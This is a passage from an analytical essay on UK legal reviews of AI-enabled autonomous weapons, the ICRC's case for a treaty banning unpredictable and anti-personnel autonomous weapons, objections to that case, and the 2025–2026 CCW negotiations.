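Few military lawyers can inspect a neural network. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, but the British procedure described earlier has no separate technical examiner. If the testers counted 3,000 frames of one lorry as 3,000 separate tests, the two lawyers who sign the review might not notice the mistake.

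According to the Lieber Institute, reviewers have traditionally concentrated on rules about weapons themselves, but with AI they may also have to consider distinction, proportionality and precautions, and other fields such as human rights law. Meanwhile, Sari and Evans describe the British legal team's capacity as limited and already stretched.

JSP 936 could help by requiring evidence from engineers outside the team that built the model. It also tells ministry teams to make suppliers prove their competence and to document where all training and test data came from. But the Lords committee warned that training data may not be available for inspection when a company has built its product on someone else's model. The ministry would also need staff who can challenge a supplier's figures, and the committee found that the ministry paid about half of what commercial employers offered. The government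 replied that it might not be able to compete directly on pay but would offer other attractions, such as interesting work and exchanges with industry.

Time is another constraint. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the ministry introduced a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI in April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average to award. A company may have finished most of its testing before it approaches the ministry, so a review can still be careful when the purchase is quick. But if the lawyers find that the tests used the wrong conditions, three months leaves little time to repeat them.

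### What the Lords asked for and what has changed

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee said it had heard "significant concerns" about whether forces could use AI-based autonomous weapons in compliance with IHL. It called on the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing them. The committee was particularly concerned about weapons that continue to learn after deployment, and wanted the government to set thresholds for triggering a new review.

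In its reply of February 2024, the government agreed with much of the diagnosis. It acknowledged that learning systems might change their behaviour and that the review process would have to adapt. It denied that reviews were simple "review and release" events, and promised to work with experts and other countries on the difficulties. It offered no threshold beyond the "material changes" test mentioned earlier, and did not say what would count as material for a learned system, which was the hard part of the committee's request.

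JSP 936 followed in November 2024 and is the ministry's most substantial step so far. It requires approval from senior officials, or in exceptional cases from ministers, for the AI projects with the greatest ethical risk, and it gives special attention to AI that helps to apply force. It says that AI will be too risky in some applications because it is difficult to assure, and that teams must not use it there. But its cover note describes many of the requirements as an "ideal end state", because the tools needed to meet them are still in development.

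The directive is much stronger on engineering and ethics than on law. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in its section on legal and ethical questions. The legal paragraphs do not specify when a new weapons review is required, and the directive sets no maximum error rate for any weapon.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on the ministry's work since then to put the directive into practice. Every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook. The lawyer Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that it includes templates for "model cards", short records of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and for "system cards",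 which cover the system around the model. A reviewer could use these to see quickly what the engineers had tested. The handbook's legal section was still missing when Sari and Evans published their article in June 2026.

Sari and Evans also report that the ministry is developing legal principles for military AI and revising its manual on the law of armed conflict. The legal branch tries to advise teams before formal reviews begin, and the Army's AI centre has brought lawyers into its work on JSP 936. The promised adaptation is therefore under way, but the government has not published a revised review procedure or the thresholds that the committee wanted.

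### How reviews could be repaired

Sari and Evans want lawyers involved earlier. Companies now develop many AI products with private money and offer them to the ministry almost finished. If a review finds a serious problem, the ministry has to accept an expensive redesign, impose restrictions that may make the product useless, or face pressure to interpret the law generously. Under JSP 936, developers are supposed to obtain their own legal advice, but a small company cannot decide what the UK thinks IHL requires. Sari and Evans want the ministry to translate its legal position into performance standards for particular uses, and to give its weapons lawyers the money and authority to advise industry. The lawyers would have to be careful, since it is harder to reject a design they helped to shape.

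Repeated reviews would need triggers that engineers can measure. For the hypothetical recogniser, these might include new training data, a different camera, deployment to a new region, or a false-flag rate in service above the approved figure. Some of these events would require only a retest, followed by another legal review if the results had changed. This would provide the thresholds the Lords committee requested without requiring a full legal review of every minor update.

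The approval could also be much more specific. It might name one version of the recogniser and allow its use only in open country within a few kilometres of the front, in daylight and without snow, for two hours after the latest reconnaissance. It could forbid learning during the mission and require the operator to call off the search if civilian traffic appears. Buchan favours conditions like these because they give commanders information they can use when they judge an attack. British reviewers can already impose limits, so this would not need a change in the law. It would need better test data, because reviewers could not justify a two-hour limit without knowing how quickly the traffic changes.

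States could also agree on how to test. France has proposed that they share information about their review procedures and jointly define best practice, and the UK and five other countries drafted a list of good practices in 2022. NATO is working on a certification standard for responsible AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* says the ministry's AI Model Arena went live in March 2026. The Arena lets suppliers test their models against military tasks, and might be used to try out common tests. But the organisation Article 36 (2016) noted that governments calling for more openness had concentrated on procedures rather than on the conclusions of reviews of relevant systems.

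Common tests would make it easier for the UK to check a supplier's figures or an ally's evidence, though it would still have to conduct its own legal review. They could specify how many vehicles to sample, what weather to test in, and what counts as an independent test. Governments would still have to decide how many civilian vehicles a system may wrongly flag before they refuse to use it, so they could reach different conclusions from identical tests.

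## The Red Cross case for new binding rules, and the replies

The ICRC wants states to settle some of these questions together in a treaty, rather than leave each country's reviewers to answer them alone. From 2015 it had asked for internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons without specifying whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) came down in favour of law and made three recommendations:

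1. Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. Ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
3. Restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, with requirements for human supervision and timely intervention.

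The ICRC's proposed rules would still allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. In an August paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) repeated that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, only "the most unacceptable ones".

### Why general rules leave room for disagreement

The ICRC's legal complaint, as its adviser Georgia Hinds told the Lords, is that states disagree about what existing IHL requires. The ICRC notes in its October 2025 paper that they do not even agree on what counts as an "attack". If a munition searches a district for six hours and destroys three military lorries, states disagree about whether this is one attack or three, and about whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when its sensors detect a lorry.

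The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so in its view the person who activates it must already be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful. Treating engagements separately also affects proportionality. At least ten states, including the UK, hold that a commander may weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC would require the commander to justify the strikes on the three lorries separately unless they were related, for instance as parts of a plan to destroy a single military objective.

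The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons builds on the existing ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC argues that someone who does not know what will trigger a weapon is in effect firing blind. It expects weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, to be among the weapons that are unpredictable. A treaty would help establish which autonomous weapons count as indiscriminate.

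The restrictions on other autonomous weapons address the risk that a target's status will change between activation and strike. A bus that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they use it, and may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as military radars, which remain military objectives throughout the delay. In 2021 it offered this as an example of a suitable limit, but its 2025 paper lists it as a requirement for new rules.

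### Weapons that attack people

People are much harder to classify than radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Sensors would record the same movements whatever the motive, but a thief who means to sell the weapons remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft.

Surrender is no easier to recognise. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Sensor data may also look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it. The ICRC thinks forces might violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors if they used large numbers of weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury.

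The ICRC concludes from this that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It does not conclude that every such use is unlawful, so the case for a complete ban also depends on ethics and on what might happen once the weapons exist.

The ethical argument is that a machine should not replace a human decision to kill. People are morally responsible for what they decide, and they can hold back even when the law would let them shoot. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier bathing in a river may decide not to shoot, but a weapon that matches sensor readings to a target profile cannot show mercy. The ICRC believes removing this deliberation also denies the dignity of the person killed. Better testing could not resolve this objection, because it would apply even to a system that never mistook a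 civilian for a soldier.

One difficulty with this ethical argument is that an artillery crew shelling a trench does not deliberate about each soldier in it either. The ICRC could reply that the crew at least chose that trench at that moment. It would find it harder to explain why an autonomous weapon may destroy a tank with four people inside but may not shoot one of them outside it. The ICRC says its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people and are most acute when people are the direct targets. It also acknowledges that those who object to machines deciding who dies do not always make clear which weapons they would rule out. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is easier to defend on legal grounds, because a tank is much easier to identify than a soldier who wants to surrender.

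The ICRC also worries about misuse. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that weapons built to target people could reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a stricter standard than the one soldiers follow against enemy fighters.

### What a treaty would add to existing law

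Some of the proposed rules would mostly state existing duties more specifically, and others would forbid attacks that are lawful now. Separating the two makes the dispute over whether the law has a gap easier to follow.

| ICRC proposal | Existing IHL | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons | Forbids weapons that users cannot direct or whose effects they cannot limit | States would have a more specific test for an existing ban |
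| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Allows attacks on enemy fighters unless they are wounded, sick or surrendering | The ban would apply even if every person hit was a lawful target |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | Also allows attacks on objects that are military by use, purpose or location | Autonomous weapons could not attack a requisitioned lorry or a hotel full of troops |
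| Allow use only where there are no civilians | Allows incidental civilian harm that is not excessive | Some proportionate attacks would become unlawful |
| Limit duration, area and number of strikes | Sets no figures, but users must be able to judge the strikes in advance | States would have an express duty to set limits |
| Require supervision and a way to intervene | Attackers must do everything feasible to stop an attack that proves unlawful | Designers would have to make intervention possible where feasible |

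The UK's claim that there is no gap in existing law is strongest against the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC says that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of its proposed limits. But the claim does not address the proposed ban on weapons that target people, because with that ban the ICRC is asking states to change the law. The ICRC told the expert group in August 2026 that it wanted this ban, and the restriction to targets that are military by nature, so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

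Landmines are a useful precedent. Distinction and proportionality applied to anti-personnel mines long before 1997, but states still agreed special restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, and a year later most of them decided that a ban was necessary. They acted because they had concluded that the general rules were not protecting people well enough, and they did not need to find a gap in IHL first.

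That conclusion was based on years of injuries, but for autonomous weapons the ICRC is asking states to act mostly on a prediction. It cites as a precedent blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone used them on the battlefield.

### Four objections

"Unpredictable" is a vague word to put in a ban. The ICRC admits that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so a manufacturer would want to know how much unpredictability the ban allows and what counts as an explanation. Engineers can measure a learned system's error rate without being able to explain its individual decisions, so the ban could cover nearly every machine-learning targeting system or very few, depending on how states interpreted "explained".

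The ICRC's 2025 paper makes the test somewhat more concrete. Users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and must understand its sensors, its target profile and its risk of error. Some vagueness is normal in IHL, which already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible". But the ICRC also promises that a treaty would bring legal certainty, and another vague term would bring little. States agreed on more precise criteria for cluster munitions. That ban exempts a weapon with explosive submunitions only if it contains fewer than ten, and each can detect and engage a single target and destroy itself electronically. Negotiators could look for similarly checkable features of autonomous weapons, though measuring how well a system can be explained is harder than counting submunitions.

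Another objection is that a ban could exclude weapons that spare civilians. Russia argued at the September 2026 meeting recorded by the United Nations that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm. The ICRC replies that people who choose a specific target should be compared with people who use a weapon that finds one for them. It thinks the autonomous weapon makes the person's task harder. Remotely piloted weapons can have guidance as good as that of autonomous ones, and bans on anti-personnel weapons have not stopped states from developing similar technology for use against objects.

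This is a good answer when a remotely controlled weapon is available. It is weaker when the enemy has jammed the radio link, and the ICRC lists jamming among the reasons armed forces want autonomy. A commander who cannot steer a drone may shell the whole trench instead, putting a farmhouse behind it in more danger. In that case, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might lead to more civilian deaths. Nobody has shown how common such cases would be, and supporters of a ban would have to argue that it prevents more harm elsewhere.

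States that refuse to join a treaty might also gain an advantage. The ICRC concedes that mines have been harder to eliminate because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. It proposes acting early, because governments find it easier to renounce a weapon that nobody has fielded. It credits this timing for the success of the bans on blinding lasers and, in 1868, on certain exploding bullets.

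It may soon be too late for this approach. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines. By November 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, activists were reporting that forces in a few conflict zones had deployed drones able to strike targets independently, though not widely. However, under the ICRC's proposals, members of a treaty could still defend themselves against a state outside it by using autonomous weapons against its missiles, radars and tanks.

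The last objection is that non-binding guidance would be quicker. The ICRC supports guidance alongside a treaty, and suggests political declarations, technical standards for testing and national moratoria. It prefers binding rules because they are more stable, and because clear rules would save developers from expensive redesigns. Guidance has not been especially quick in the CCW. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and had agreed eleven guiding principles by 2019. The expert group then needed 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to agree elements whose legal force is still undecided. A few like-minded governments could move faster, and treaty negotiations would not prevent them from doing so.

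### Legal reviews in the rolling text

Weapons reviews would still be needed under a treaty, because someone in each country would have to check new weapons against it. A new ban would give reviewers another rule to apply, as the ban on cluster munitions already does in the UK. It could also simplify their work, because it is much easier to find out whether a weapon's target profile represents a person than to predict whether the weapon will recognise surrender. The ICRC calls reviews essential but says they are "not a substitute" for international limits.

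The UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) combined the two in its drafts. *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of 18 December, prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the UK's phrase but adds "control". Under the draft, states should put this into practice by limiting targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, and by ensuring that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through machine learning without human intervention.

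Box IV of the draft covers legal reviews. Under it, states should review autonomous weapons before deploying them, and again after changes that significantly affect how they identify, select or engage targets. This wording is more specific than the UK's reference to "material changes". States should also test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, train the people who use them and try to prevent operators from trusting the machine too readily.

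All of this follows an introductory phrase saying that states should do these things "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group on 4 March, asked for the phrase to be removed because the campaign wanted the section's requirements to become part of a binding instrument. The phrase is odd for a country like the UK, which Article 36 already requires to conduct reviews, because it could suggest that reviews are voluntary.

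There is a reasonable case for keeping the phrase. It makes clear that the list does not replace any existing duty, and states outside Additional Protocol I would probably resist a text implying that Article 36 already binds them. Deleting it would also achieve little by itself, because the verb would still be "should", and negotiators would need "must" or "shall" to create an obligation.

The draft changed again before the final session. By July 2026, according to the ICRC, it called for stricter testing, in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for weapons whose operation was predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But the drafters had removed the December version's restriction of targets to military objects, and the text still did not ban targeting people. The ICRC nevertheless considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states to preserve it.

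The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September after what the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) called intense negotiations. At the United Nations meeting that followed, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed elements include a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures covering a weapon's whole life cycle, and provisions on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Neither Austria nor the chair said which paragraphs. The group recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so every government remained free to reopen them.

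### The October vote and the November conference

Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Many of them had not committed themselves to a treaty. Halfway through the review conference three weeks later, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted only 98 states that supported one, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

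Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference kept Schialer's end date but not the commitment to negotiate a treaty. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a promise that the result would be binding, the Associated Press reported. Experts can therefore draft treaty-like text while governments still disagree about whether it will become a treaty. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might view it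 less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Supporters of a treaty have another way to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained in August that a majority of the CCW's parties, at least 65, could convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By September, 70 parties had backed negotiations on the rolling text, so there may be enough support. But some of them might not support a conference that the main military powers opposed.
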